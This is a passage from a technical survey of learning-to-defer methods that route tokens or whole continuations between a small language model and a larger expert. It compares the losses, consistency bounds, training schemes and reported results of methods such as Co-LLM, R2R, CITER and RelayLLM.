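The one-time loss treats the rejector as a function of the input alone, as if it could choose a handover point before the predictor starts. The rejector that Rayan and Tewari train also uses information from the predictor. For summaries, it gets the predictor's internal states from reading the article and writing the summary, along with the predictor's log scores. For tours, it gets the network's representation of the cities and the log scores of the network's choices.

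The system seems to need a complete draft before it can choose a handover point, because it uses the states and scores for the output. Rayan and Tewari never say this directly, so anyone building on their method should check it in the code.

Because the rejector sees the full draft, it can detect that the sentence went wrong after "strike" and hand over at that word, even if the predictor was confident when generating it. But the expert can't start until the draft is finished, and neither the loss nor AUDC includes that delay.

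In TokenRouter's test, the small model took 6.0 milliseconds per token and the large one took 27.9. At those speeds, the large model would need 558 milliseconds to write a 20-token summary, ignoring the time to process the article. Handing over at point 6 would take about 449 milliseconds if the small model wrote only the five tokens that the system keeps. If the small model wrote a full draft first, the total would be about 539 milliseconds, and most of the time saved would be lost. With a full draft, any handover before point 6 would take longer than using the large model for everything.

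The delay would be smaller if the rejector read only the input, or decided after each token whether to stop. Reading only the input would give up information about the draft. Deciding after each token would need different training, because the rejector would have to judge whether to hand over before seeing the later tokens.

### When many points are almost equally good

Research on systems with many experts suggests another reason to limit the number of handover points. Montreuil and colleagues study losses that train a classifier and the deferral decision together, with labels and experts sharing one softmax. In the earlier example of Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate, the best label had a share of 0.37 and the expert 0.47. With ten identical copies of that expert, the shares would fall to 0.07 for the label and 0.09 for each copy. The best decision would stay the same, but an example that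 all ten copies get right would have 11 times as much influence on training as one they all get wrong. Training would then concentrate on easy examples where the experts agree.

Montreuil and colleagues' alternative keeps a softmax for the labels but estimates separately how likely each expert is to be right. In a simulation with 24 overlapping experts, its error rate exceeded the lowest possible rate by 0.0002, compared with 0.348 for the shared softmax.

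Another loss rewards only the highest-scoring correct expert on each example. This removes the extra influence, but training then lowers the scores of all the other correct experts. In one simulation, a system trained this way never chose a rare specialist on examples that the specialist and other experts all got right, while a system using separate estimates chose it 99.4 percent of the time.

These results don't transfer directly to one-time deferral. Rayan and Tewari's predictor is fixed, so their surrogate can't damage a classifier trained at the same time. The surrogate also rewards every good handover point, so it doesn't treat point 11 as a mistake just because point 6 is slightly better. But the handover points still share a softmax, and many are nearly identical. This may partly explain why 21 points did worse than four on the summaries, although no experiment has separated this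 effect from the noise in ROUGE-1.

Separate estimates might also work for choosing a handover point. The rejector would predict the output loss at each point, add the current query price and choose the point with the lowest total. Montreuil and colleagues give a version of their loss that allows any cost between 0 and 1, so it could handle a summary's ROUGE-1 loss, but they don't test it on partial answers.

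With this design, each estimate would need only completions from its own point, which suits budgeted querying. The operator could also change the price without retraining, whereas Rayan and Tewari's rejector has the price built into its training weights.

On the other hand, separate estimates could easily put similar points in the wrong order. In the worked example, an error of 0.02 is enough to reverse the order of points 6 and 11, though choosing point 11 by mistake would raise the total by only 0.01. An error would matter much more if it made a point with a much higher total look like a good choice.

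### When one point is usually best

A rejector may also have trouble learning about handover points that are rarely the best choice. In *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings*, Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2026) study this problem with several fixed experts. They argue that a router can come to favour the expert that is most often best and neglect the specialists. Because the experts are fixed, their setting is closer to one-time deferral than joint training is.

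In one test on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, three simulated experts covered 70, 20 and 10 percent of the data. An existing method sent only 0.04 percent of the images to the third expert. The proposed method, MILD, sent it 10.07 percent and reduced the error rate from 34.9 to 33.7 percent. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, MILD reduced the error rate from 4.7 to 2.5 percent, although the existing method already used all three experts.

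MILD divides the gaps between scores by a different margin parameter for each expert. The theory suggests making this parameter proportional to the cube root of the number of examples assigned to the expert, with a further adjustment for the size of the inputs. An expert assigned fewer examples gets a smaller parameter, so the same shortfall in its score produces a larger loss.

The same imbalance could easily arise with handover points. If never deferring is best for most articles, the rejector might learn never to defer, even on the few that would benefit from a handover at point 6. Rayan and Tewari got poor results with extreme query prices, which fits this explanation, but they don't report how often each point was best or how often the rejector chose it.

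MILD could also overcorrect and hand over at rare points too often if its margin parameters are unequal. Cortes and colleagues state a consistency bound for any positive margin parameters, but a simple calculation seems to contradict it when the parameters differ. Suppose two options have average weights of 0.55 and 0.45 and margin parameters of 2 and 1. When their scores are equal, training pushes towards each option in proportion to its weight divided by its parameter, which is 0.275 for the first and 0.45 for the second. Even with unlimited data, training would favour the second option, although the first is cheaper.

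An operator can check for imbalance before trying any of this by counting how many articles have their lowest total at each handover point. This requires no further expert calls, because the totals are already needed for training.

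## Training a rejector to decide at every token

A token-level rejector decides whether the predictor or the expert should supply each token, whereas a one-time rejector makes a single choice for all the remaining text. Because each token-level decision is binary, the loss is simpler than the one for handover points. However, the training data is harder to produce because the text before each token depends on the rejector's earlier decisions.

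### The loss at one position

At position j, the rejector uses the input and the text so far to compute a score r_j. Let l_j be the predictor's loss on its next token and c_j the deferral cost of the expert's. The token-level loss of Rayan and Tewari has the same two branches as whole deferral:

- if r_j < 0, the predictor writes the token and the system pays l_j;
- if r_j ≥ 0, the expert writes it and the system pays c_j.

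The loss for the whole output is the average over its L positions. The surrogate, also averaged over positions, replaces the jump at zero with a smooth function φ:

l_j φ(r_j) + c_j φ(−r_j).

One choice for φ is the logistic loss, φ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)), which is large when z is very negative and close to zero when z is large and positive. A high predictor loss therefore raises the score, towards deferring, and a high deferral cost lowers it.

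To find the best score, fix the input and the text so far, and write A for the expected value of l_j and B for the expected value of c_j. The expected surrogate is

A log(1 + e^(−r)) + B log(1 + e^r),

and its slope is (B e^r − A)/(1 + e^r). The slope is negative while e^r is below A/B and positive above it, so the lowest point is at

r = log(A/B).

This is positive exactly when A is greater than B. The sign of the best score therefore reproduces the rule of deferring when the predictor's expected loss exceeds the expected deferral cost.

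Suppose that at the fifteenth word of the ferry summary, the predictor's error rate on similar cases is 0.50, the expert's is 0.10, and the query price is 0.20. Then A is 0.50, B is 0.30 and the best score is log(0.50/0.30), or 0.51, so the system defers. The expected surrogate is 0.53 at that score, 0.55 at zero and 0.63 at −0.51, where the system would wrongly keep the predictor's word. At the third word, where the predictor gives similar probabilities to "company" and "operator", suppose its error rate is 0.40 and the expert's is 0.35. Then B is 0.55 and the best score is −0.32, so the predictor writes the word.

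### What the consistency theorem assumes

Rayan and Tewari prove that this surrogate is consistent for a fixed predictor. They assume that the predictor's loss and the deferral cost have upper limits, and that the deferral cost never falls below some positive floor. They also require φ to give the right sign in ordinary yes-or-no classification, which the logistic loss does. If M is the largest possible predictor loss plus the largest possible deferral cost, the bound is

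excess token-level loss ≤ M × Γ(surrogate excess / floor).

For the logistic loss, Γ(z) is at most √(2z). The floor is the cost of asking an expert who turns out to be right, so if an error costs 1 and a query costs 0.20, the floor is 0.20 and M is 2.20. A surrogate excess of 0.0001 limits the true excess to about 0.07. If the query price drops to 0.01, M falls to 2.01 and the floor to 0.01, but the limit on the true excess rises to about 0.28. As the floor approaches zero, the bound becomes too loose to guarantee anything.

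The floor matters less than this suggests. The proof divides by A + B and uses the floor only to keep that sum above zero. But when A and B are both close to zero, a wrong decision can add little to the loss. As with the one-time bound, the concavity of Γ allows a tighter version that uses M in both places and needs no floor. This version, which Rayan and Tewari don't state, gives √(2M × surrogate excess), or about 0.02 in the same example.

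The token-level bound for a finite training set also looks better than the one-time bound, because it averages the rejector's complexity over positions, while the one-time bound grows with the number of handover points. However, these results all take the text so far as given and ignore how a token affects later ones, which the next section covers.

### What the news-summary experiment leaves out

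The XSUM experiment gives either model a penalty of 1 for a token that is absent from the reference summary and 0 otherwise, so each training position falls into one of four cases.

| Predictor's token | Expert's token | Surrogate | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 0 | none |
| absent | present | φ(r) | pushes it up |
| present | absent | φ(−r) | pushes it down |
| absent | absent | φ(r) + φ(−r) | pulls it towards zero |

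The theorem as stated requires the deferral cost to have a positive lower bound, so it doesn't cover the experiment, where the cost is zero whenever the expert's token is in the reference. The tighter bound doesn't have this requirement, so the gap is in the presentation and gives little reason to distrust the rejector. If the expert is never wrong in some context, the best score there is infinite but still has the right sign.

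The missing query price is a bigger problem, because this rejector learns which model is more likely to produce a matching word, not whether the improvement is worth paying for. Raising the threshold after training reduces spending, but it isn't equivalent to including the price, because the score depends on the ratio of A to B and a price has to be compared with their difference.

At the fifteenth word, the error rates of 0.50 and 0.10 give a score of log 5, or 1.61, when there is no query price. At an easier word, the predictor's error rate might be 0.06 and the expert's 0.01, which would give a higher score of log 6, or 1.79. Any threshold that defers the fifteenth word therefore also defers the easier one, although deferring lowers the error rate by 0.40 at the fifteenth word and by only 0.05 at the easier one. At a query price of 0.20, only the fifteenth word is worth deferring. Including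 the price in c_j during training would fix this, but only for that price.

The measured AUDC is still valid, since it is computed from actual summary losses at actual numbers of deferred tokens. It is good evidence that the rejector can find places where t5-base does better than t5-small. But "cost" in this experiment meant only the expert's errors, so the result doesn't show whether training with a query price works.

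### Training on text that two models wrote

Training the rejector to decide at the sixteenth word requires the first fifteen, which depend on its own earlier decisions. The text reads "because of a crack" if the rejector deferred at the fifteenth word and "because of a strike" if it didn't. The reference summary can't supply these words, because neither model will reproduce it word for word in use.

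One solution is teacher forcing, which usually means training a model on the correct text but here means following the correct decisions. At each earlier position, the system uses the expert's token if l_j is greater than c_j and the predictor's otherwise. The rejector therefore learns only from text in which every earlier decision was right, but in use it will make mistakes. After failing to defer at "strike", it has to decide whether to defer in a sentence about an industrial dispute, which was absent from its training.

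The alternative is to build the text from the rejector's own decisions throughout training, including its mistakes. Scheduled sampling is a compromise that randomly chooses between the correct decision and the rejector's own at each token. Rayan and Tewari used only correct decisions for the first five passes through the data. They then multiplied the probability of using the correct decision by 0.95 after every pass until it reached one half, which takes about 14 passes.

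They tested each option with two kinds of network. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) carries information from one token to the next, while a multilayer perceptron (MLP) uses only the current input at each token. The table gives the AUDC on XSUM, with the standard deviation over five runs in brackets.

| Training text | LSTM | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Rejector's own decisions | 1323.92 (25.34) | 1375.48 (34.57) |
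| Scheduled sampling | 1324.83 (27.04) | 1377.01 (31.92) |
| Correct decisions (teacher forcing) | 1340.43 (20.24) | 1387.49 (25.96) |

The untrained threshold on the predictor's token probability scored 1354.78. With every kind of training text, the MLP did worse than this threshold and the LSTM did better, so a trained token-level rejector isn't always better than an untrained rule. Switching from the MLP to the LSTM lowered the AUDC by about 52, while dropping teacher forcing lowered the LSTM's by about 17. The LSTM's memory could explain the larger drop, but Rayan and Tewari don't give the MLP's size, so the LSTM may also have been the larger network.

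The evidence against teacher forcing is weaker. The effect of teacher forcing is smaller than the standard deviations of the AUDC, although it goes in the same direction for both networks. Scheduled sampling did almost as well as using only the rejector's own decisions, so the rejector may need only some exposure to its own mistakes.

Training the token-level rejector took about five hours on 800 examples, while the one-time rejector took a couple of minutes on 2,400 examples, not counting the time to generate its completions. One likely reason is that the text changes as the token-level rejector learns, so the system has to query both models again on every pass. With teacher forcing, the correct decisions depend only on the two models, so for 800 summaries of 20 tokens, the system could collect 16,000 expert tokens once and reuse them. Training on the rejector's own decisions would take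 up to 1.6 million expert tokens over the maximum of 100 passes. If the expert is expensive, teacher forcing could be worth using even if it produces a slightly worse rejector.

Rayan and Tewari also trained and used the token-level rejector only on examples with summaries of fewer than 15 words, while the one-time rejector's training data had summaries of up to 20 words. This makes their comparison of the two kinds of deferral less direct than it looks.

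### Learning the choice without labels

Other researchers have trained token-level rejectors without measuring a loss for each model's token. Shen, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Decode Collaboratively with Multiple Language Models*, treat the choice of model as a latent variable, which means that it affects the text but the training data doesn't record it. Their system, Co-LLM, gives the correct next token a combined probability of

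(1 − q) × (predictor's probability) + q × (expert's probability),

where q is the rejector's probability of deferring. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this sum. If the predictor gives the correct token a probability of 0.2 and the expert gives it 0.8, raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the combined probability from 0.50 to 0.74. The rejector therefore learns to defer where the expert is better at predicting the training text, and nobody has to mark those places.

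Co-LLM uses rough labels only to set the rejector's initial weights. The labels mark a token for deferral when the expert's most probable token is correct and the predictor's is not. Later training can move the rejector away from these labels. Shen and colleagues report that this worked better than keeping the labels fixed.

Training also updates the predictor, which can then leave difficult tokens to the expert, much as in Mozannar and Sontag's two-group example. The expert stays fixed, and training needs only the probability it assigns to each correct token, so a model behind a commercial API can be the expert if the API returns that probability.

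Co-LLM's training objective doesn't include cost. If the expert always gives the correct token a probability of 0.81 and the predictor gives it 0.80, the best deferral probability q is 1, however much the expert costs. The operator can only limit spending after training, by deferring only when q exceeds a threshold. Co-LLM also trains on the correct answers, so the rejector never learns from text that the two models wrote together.

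In one experiment, the predictor was a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and the expert was Llemma-34B, a mathematics model. On school maths problems from GSM8K, the pair scored 43.5 percent, compared with 34.5 percent for the predictor fine-tuned by itself and 14.5 percent for the expert. On the harder MATH problems, the pair scored 24.5 percent, compared with 7.6 percent for the predictor and 6.3 percent for the expert.

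The expert could supply useful tokens even though it scored less than half as well as the predictor, which would make handing it whole questions look pointless. This is probably partly because Llemma had no fine-tuning on these tasks and the predictor provided the structure of the answer. The models are now old and the tests used only 200 and 750 problems, but the gain on MATH is too large to be noise.

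### Labelling the tokens that change the reasoning

Co-LLM gives the expert credit for predicting the exact next word, even when the predictor's alternative would have done just as well. Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *R2R*, try to separate differences in wording from differences in reasoning. They label the training data in four steps:

1. The large model writes a complete solution.
2. The small model predicts the next token at every position in that solution. If it predicts the same token as the large model, the label is "small model".
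3. Where the tokens differ, the large model continues from the small model's token to the end of the sentence.
4. A third model compares that sentence with the original. If the meaning is the same, the difference is neutral and the label is again "small model". If the meaning has changed, the token is divergent and the label is "large model".

For example, writing "let us" instead of "let's" is neutral, while writing "strike" instead of "crack" would be divergent. In 7.6 million tokens of maths, code and general questions, the small model's choice differed from the large one's at 10.8 percent of tokens, but only 4.9 percent of all tokens were divergent. The divergent share was 2.8 percent for maths and 9.7 percent for general questions. Producing the labels took about 2.3 days on eight GPUs.

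Fu and colleagues then train a router with 56 million parameters to predict these labels. The router takes in the small model's internal state, the token the small model has just chosen, and the scores of its 100 most likely tokens. The scores are useful because the small model's average entropy was 3.8 times as high at divergent tokens as elsewhere. The chosen token is useful too, because rare tokens were more likely to be divergent.

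Fu and colleagues define cost in R2R as the number of parameters activated, summed over all tokens. They label each token for the small model unless that would reduce quality, but the labels don't weigh quality against cost. A divergence that ruins the answer gets the same label as one that barely matters, and doubling the large model's cost would leave the labels unchanged. Any trade-off has to come from the router's threshold.

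In the TokenRouter paper, Fu and colleagues write that R2R can match a 32-billion-parameter model while sending it only 5 percent of tokens, compared with about 40 percent for a router that assigns whole questions. That 5 percent is close to the share of divergent tokens in R2R's training data, but the tests in the original R2R paper used the large model for 12.9 percent of tokens. The higher share matches that paper's reported average of 5.6 billion parameters per token, which is 1.5 billion for every token plus 32 billion for 12.9 percent of them. At 5 percent, the average would be 3.1 billion.

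R2R's quality claim holds up fairly well when the large model generates 12.9 percent of tokens. On the AIME competition problems, R2R was 4.6 times as accurate as the small model, and the large model was 4.8 times as accurate. R2R ran 2.8 times as fast as the large model. With the Qwen3 models in the tests described earlier, R2R used the large model for 19 percent of tokens in one case and after 35 percent of the small model's steps in another. The share evidently depends heavily on the models and the threshold, so 5 percent isn't a safe planning assumption for an operator.

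The gap between 5 and 12.9 percent also suggests that the labels are hard to predict. When the system followed the labelling procedure directly, it solved 16 of 17 AIME problems that the large model had solved. It apparently needed the large model for about 3 percent of tokens, though the paper names the small model here, which must be a slip. A trained router has to predict which tokens are divergent before the rest of the sentence has been generated, and it seems to defer several times as often to reduce the risk of missing them.

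R2R's training text has the same weakness as teacher forcing. The large model wrote all of it, but the small model writes most of the text when R2R is in use. Hundreds of neutral differences may add up to text that looks quite unlike the training data.

### Training only where the experts disagree

A rejector learns little about which model is better from most positions, because every model would write the same token there. In *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) leave those positions out when they train their router to choose a model, because punctuation and function words would otherwise dominate the training. The router chooses among three specialists, in mathematics, coding and following instructions. At each position where the specialists' top choices differ, it assigns a weight to every specialist and combines their log probabilities using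 these weights. The routing loss is the negative logarithm of the combined probability for the correct token.

FusionRoute applies no penalty for querying a specialist at any stage. The specialists within each set are the same size, so none takes more compute than another, and the router is a language model that runs at every token.

The same filter could be harmful when the predictor is a small model and the expert is a large one, because the rejector should learn not to query the expert when both would write the same token. Suppose the models disagree in 10 percent of similar cases, where the predictor is wrong 80 percent of the time and the expert 10 percent. A rejector trained only on disagreements would estimate that deferring saves 0.70 of an error. The true average across all the similar cases is 0.07, well below a query penalty of 0.20. R2R avoids this overestimate by labelling the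 small model as the correct choice at every position where the models agree.

During generation, FusionRoute adds the router's own log probabilities to those of the chosen specialist and picks the next token from the result. If the specialist gives "strike" a probability of 0.6 and "crack" 0.4, while the router gives them 0.2 and 0.8, multiplying and rescaling gives "crack" a probability of 0.73. The router can therefore correct a specialist without having to find a better one. It learns to do this in a second stage of training, from pairs of better and worse answers.

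Xiong and colleagues justify the correction with a theorem about routing alone. The theorem assumes that a router knows how good each next token would be if an ideal writer finished the answer. No routing method can guarantee finding a nearly ideal sequence of choices among the specialists from this information, even if one exists. A token may score well because an ideal writer would continue well from it, although none of the available models can. R2R's labels have a milder version of this problem, because the large model finishes every sentence that the third model judges, while in use the small model usually has to finish the sentence.

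With specialists based on Llama-3, FusionRoute averaged 56.6 percent over five benchmarks, compared with 51.2 for the best single specialist and 53.6 for one model with the same training but no specialists. FusionRoute was 3 or 4 points behind the relevant specialist on three of the benchmarks and 2 points ahead on the other two. These results are a little less favourable than Xiong and colleagues' claim that FusionRoute matches or exceeds the specialists in their own fields.

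Using the maths specialist for the two maths benchmarks, the coding specialist for the two coding ones and the instruction specialist for the last would average 57.8 percent. With the smaller Gemma-2 models, this rule would average 44.6 percent, compared with 42.6 for FusionRoute. FusionRoute beat the other methods that Xiong and colleagues tested, but its results don't establish that switching within an answer is better than choosing the right specialist at the start. Its advantage is that nobody has to identify the type of question.

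### Changing the price without retraining

None of these methods can easily adapt to a new query price. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, come closer for rejectors trained after the predictor. They weight each training example by exp(−loss/γ), where loss measures how badly a model does on the example and γ is the temperature. With γ = 0.5, a right answer has a weight of 1 and a wrong one has a weight of about 0.14.

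The method computes one weight for the predictor and one for the expert. In effect, this creates two versions of the data: one in which the predictor's successes are more common, and one in which the expert's are. The rejector learns to tell the two versions apart. Its score represents the density ratio, which is how common an input is in the predictor's version relative to the expert's. With the logistic loss, the training loss is

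(predictor's weight) × φ(s) + (expert's weight) × φ(−s).

This has the same form as the token-level surrogate, but a high score s now means the predictor should keep the case. The system defers when the ratio falls below a threshold.

The query price doesn't appear in this loss. It enters mainly through the threshold, which works better here than with the token-level surrogate. The two words from before have error rates of 0.50 and 0.10 at the first and 0.06 and 0.01 at the second. At γ = 0.5, the ratio of average weights is 0.62 for the first and 0.96 for the second. As the operator raises the threshold, the system defers the first word well before the second, which is the right order and the opposite of the one log(A/B) gives.

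The match to a query price is only approximate if both models have the same temperature. Soen and colleagues prove exact consistency when the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, but the two temperatures must then differ if the price is above zero. With a price of 0.20 and an expert temperature of 0.5, the predictor's temperature has to be about 0.75. The temperatures affect the training weights, so an operator who wants the exact guarantee still has to retrain the rejector when the price changes.

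For equal temperatures, the more general theorem has an extra error term, and its threshold can make the system defer too rarely. With γ = 0.5 and a price of 0.20, the system defers only if the ratio is at most 0.67. If the predictor is wrong 40 percent of the time and the expert 10 percent, the ratio is 0.72, so the system keeps the token, although deferring would reduce the error rate by 0.30, which is more than the price. In practice, an operator would choose the threshold using validation data.

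Soen and colleagues tested the method with equal temperatures on image classification, where a small network could defer to a larger one. On clean data, all the methods performed similarly. When some labels were wrong, some classes were rare, or the expert was a specialist, the new losses were usually the best or second best. Directly predicting the difference between the two models' correctness worked better in two of these settings but failed badly in a third, so the main advantage of the new losses is reliability.

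The experiments involved no text and no partial deferral, so applying these losses to tokens would be an extrapolation. Each position, together with the text so far, would be one example, and the rejector would still have to learn from text that both models wrote. The losses do look well suited to positions where both models would write the same token, which are the great majority. The models' weights are equal there, so the ratio is 1. The threshold for any positive price is below 1, so the rejector would learn to keep those tokens.

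## Counting the effect of a deferral on later tokens

The token-level surrogate takes the preceding text as given, but each choice between the predictor and the expert changes the text for every later position. If the expert writes "crack" instead of "strike" and this helps the predictor choose its next few words, the benefit appears only in the losses for those words.

Rayan and Tewari expect a deferral's effect on later tokens to reduce the number of later expert calls, but their surrogate's best score at each position depends only on the two losses at that position. Training the rejector on text that contains its own mistakes teaches it to handle them, but doesn't penalize an earlier decision for the problems it causes later.

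The one-time objective does include the effect, because it scores the complete text that results from each handover.

### A five-token example

Suppose an output has five tokens. The predictor gets the first one wrong with probability 0.2, and an error costs 1. Each deferral costs 0.3, and the expert is always right. If the first token is right, the predictor writes the other four correctly by itself. If it is wrong, the predictor would get all four wrong. The rejector can recognise this, so it defers each of them. The expected total costs are:

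- keeping the first token: 0.2 + 0.2 × 4 × 0.3 = 0.44;
- deferring the first token: 0.30.

The one-position rule compares 0.2 with 0.3 and keeps the token. All its later decisions are correct, but the total is still nearly 50% higher than necessary.

Each later token adds 0.06 to the cost of keeping, so deferring is better whenever at least two tokens follow. In a 20-token output, keeping would cost 1.34. But if a single expert token were enough to correct the predictor after a mistake, keeping would cost only 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.26, and the one-position rule would be right. The better choice therefore depends on how many expert tokens it takes to repair a mistake.

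With one-time deferral, the expert can't generate only the first token. Handing over at the start means using the expert for all five tokens, at a total cost of 1.50. Never handing over costs 0.2 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.00, and handing over at a later token costs 1.10 to 1.40. A rejector that has to choose the handover point in advance would therefore never defer.

### Working backwards from the last token

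The exact calculation starts at the end of the output. Let s_j be the prompt and the text before position j, and let V_j(s_j) be the lowest expected cost from position j to the end. Write s_j + h for the text after the predictor adds its token, and s_j + e for the text after the expert adds its own. For repeated deferral,

V_j(s_j) = min{ E[l_j + V_{j+1}(s_j + h)], E[c_j + V_{j+1}(s_j + e)] }, with V_{L+1} = 0.

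Each option has an immediate cost, l_j or c_j, and a future cost, which assumes that the system makes the best decisions from then on. The system should defer when

E[l_j] − E[c_j] + E[V_{j+1}(s_j + h)] − E[V_{j+1}(s_j + e)] > 0.

The one-position rule uses only the immediate costs. In the example, V_2 is 1.2 after a wrong token and 0 after a right one. Keeping saves 0.10 immediately but adds 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24 to the future cost, so deferring is better by 0.14. When both models would write the same token, the future costs are equal and the one-position rule is exact.

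A single handover is an optimal-stopping problem, in which the system watches events unfold and chooses when to act. Let D_j(s_j) be the expected cost of handing over now. It covers the query price for all the remaining tokens and the expert's errors, including any that the existing text causes. Then

W_j(s_j) = min{ D_j(s_j), E[l_j + W_{j+1}(s_j + h)] }, with W_{L+1} = 0.

The second option is to wait while the predictor writes one more token, then make the same choice with the longer text. The value of waiting is D_j(s_j) minus the cost of waiting. Waiting usually saves the cost of one expert token and reveals the predictor's next token before the next choice, but it risks a mistake that the expert can't undo. For a whole-text score such as ROUGE-1, l_j is zero, D_j includes the loss of the completed output, and W_{L+1} is the loss of the predictor's unaided output.

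In the five-token example, handing over at the start costs 1.50 and waiting costs 0.2 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.44, so the value of waiting is 1.06. The best first move is therefore to wait, which is the opposite of the best first move for repeated deferral.

| What the system can do | Best first move | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Defer any token | defer | 0.30 |
| Hand over once, deciding as the text appears | keep | 0.44 |
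| Hand over once, at a point chosen in advance | keep | 1.00 |

Seeing the first token before deciding whether to hand over gives an advantage of 0.56 here. A one-time rejector that reads only the input does not have this advantage.

Solving either recursion exactly is impractical for real text. Even if both models always write their most probable token, repeated deferral can produce up to about a million different 20-token summaries. A practical system has to estimate the future costs from a sample of completed outputs.

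### How much damage remains after the expert returns

*What Does a Token Cost?* (Du, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares how small models perform when they predict one token and when they write several. The researchers had Qwen2.5-72B write solutions to maths and programming problems, and kept the correct ones. Smaller models then tried to predict each token of these solutions, given the correct text before it. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, predicted 92 to 95 percent of the tokens correctly.

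In a second test, a small model continued a correct solution from its midpoint for up to 64 tokens, and the 72-billion-parameter model then finished it. The table gives the accuracy loss, in percentage points, compared with letting the large model continue without interruption. It covers 1,758 problems with 16 attempts each, and standard errors are in brackets.

| Tokens from the small model | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
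|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 (0.19) | 0.30 (0.16) | 0.06 (0.15) |
| 8 | 0.86 (0.26) | 0.71 (0.21) | 0.18 (0.19) |
| 16 | 2.19 (0.30) | 1.37 (0.26) | 0.22 (0.21) |
| 32 | 4.53 (0.39) | 2.43 (0.30) | 0.55 (0.23) |
| 64 | 9.44 (0.50) | 4.68 (0.39) | 1.50 (0.30) |

The large model finished every solution, so these losses come from errors that it did not correct. From 16 tokens onwards, the smallest model's accuracy loss roughly doubles each time the length doubles. That looks more like steady accumulation than errors causing further errors, although the one-token result is too noisy to rule out a slower start. At the error rates from the first test, 64 tokens would contain about three to five departures from the reference, yet accuracy fell by less than 10 points, so most departures must be harmless or repairable.

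Du and colleagues found that the difficulty of individual words poorly predicted the accuracy lost when the smallest model wrote the whole second half of a solution. For each problem, they measured the share of second-half words that only a model with at least 14 billion parameters could reproduce. The rank correlation between this share and the lost accuracy was only 0.195.

A further test shows how well the one-position measure can work when the text doesn't change. Du and colleagues set a router to use the smallest model only where it would write the same token as the largest one, with those positions identified in advance. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, accuracy was 69.6 percent, compared with 69.2 for the large model alone, and the estimated time per problem fell from 19.0 to 5.1 seconds. The best confidence threshold reached 68.4 percent in 7.6 seconds. No router could do this in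 practice, because identifying the positions requires the large model's finished answer. Total computation fell by only 5 percent, since the large model still had to process the small model's tokens.

### Deferring before the trouble starts

Work on medical decisions addressed the long-run effect of deferral before work on language models did. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2023), in *Learning-to-Defer for Sequential Medical Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, study systems that make a series of decisions and can defer to a human expert at any step. They call earlier methods myopic because those methods consider each step separately and use only the immediate prediction.

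Sequential learning to defer uses reinforcement learning, which trains a system on the rewards that follow from its actions. The system learns a model of how the situation changes after each action, then compares deferring now with deferring one step later, allowing for further deferrals after that. This is close to the value of waiting in the stopping recursion, except that the expert doesn't have to keep control. The system can therefore defer before anything looks wrong if its own next action would probably lead to a worse outcome later.

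Joshi and colleagues report a better trade-off between outcomes and the number of deferrals on synthetic, semi-synthetic and real data in which the dynamics change over time. Unlike a medical system, a text generator doesn't have to learn how its state changes, because the next state is the old text plus a token. But finding out how a token affects the rest of the answer still requires generating it.

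### Labels from completed answers

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CITER*, bring the long-run effect into a token-level router for language models. Their objective is a Q-function, the expected total reward from choosing a model now and following the routing rule afterwards. The reward covers both the accuracy of the final answer and the cost of generating it. Estimating that value directly is difficult, so they label positions in reference answers with the model the router should prefer:

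1. If the small model's next token matches the reference, the label is "small model".
2. If only the large model's token matches, the label is "large model".
3. If neither matches, the system adds the small model's token and completes the answer with the current router. The label is "small model" if the final answer is correct and "large model" if it isn't.

At least one model matches the reference at about 80 to 90 percent of positions, so the system needs relatively few completions. After training, the new router produces fresh labels for another round. On a set of common-sense questions, the second round cut the cost by about 5 percent at the same accuracy, and a third made little difference.

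The shortcut also removes much of the long-run effect from the labels. In the five-token example, the expert always matches the reference, so the system never runs a completion at the first token. The label is "small model" 80 percent of the time and "large model" 20 percent, as it would be if the other four tokens didn't depend on the first. No threshold on the router's score could then separate a token that seriously affects later tokens from an equally uncertain one that has no effect on them. These labels, like R2R's, don't account for the query price.

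Zheng and colleagues tested CITER with Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-72B on five sets of questions. They measured efficiency by how much data the hardware has to move, which largely determines generation speed. To isolate the long-run effect, they also trained a simpler version that labels every position where neither model predicts the correct token as "small model". Compared with this version, the full version moved up to 42 percent less data at the same accuracy, or was up to 23 percent more accurate while moving the same amount of data.

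These are the largest gains on any dataset, but the simpler version is a weak baseline because it labels the hardest positions as easy. Labelling all those positions "large model" would have been a better test of whether the completions matter. The comparison with Co-LLM is also a little uncertain, since the paper reports a saving of up to 30 percent in its introduction but 27 percent in its results section.

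### Letting the small model ask for help

CITER runs a separate router before every token. In *RelayLLM* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the small model itself triggers the deferral by writing a special command containing a number n. The large model then supplies the next n tokens, and the small model resumes. The command therefore determines both when the large model starts and how many tokens it writes.

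To teach the small model the command, Huang and colleagues first insert it at random places in the model's own answers. Reinforcement learning follows. The system generates a group of answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The simple version of the reward is

(1 if the final answer is correct, 0 if not) − (share of tokens from the large model).

The reward depends on the finished answer, so it reflects everything that happens after each request for help. However, it makes short requests almost free. Ten expert tokens in a 1,000-token answer reduce the reward by only 0.01. A second version depends on how the other answers in the group turned out:

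- If at least one answer was correct without help, every correct unaided answer gets 1.5. Correct answers with help get the simple reward, and wrong ones get nothing.
- If only answers with help were correct, they get the simple reward, and unaided answers get −1.
- If no answer was correct, each one gets a reward equal to the large model's share of its tokens.

Unnecessary help therefore reduces the reward by at least 0.5, regardless of how few tokens the small model requests or the expert's price. When every answer fails, the reward favours the ones that used the expert most. Huang and colleagues added that rule to encourage exploration. Removing it lowered average accuracy from 49.52 to 47.56 percent and the large model's share of tokens from 1.07 to 0.65 percent.

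The next table gives the averages over six maths benchmarks, with Qwen3-1.7B as the small model and Qwen3-8B as the large one.

| System | Accuracy, percent | Tokens from the large model, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 42.50 | 0 |
| Small model with reinforcement learning only | 44.06 | 0 |
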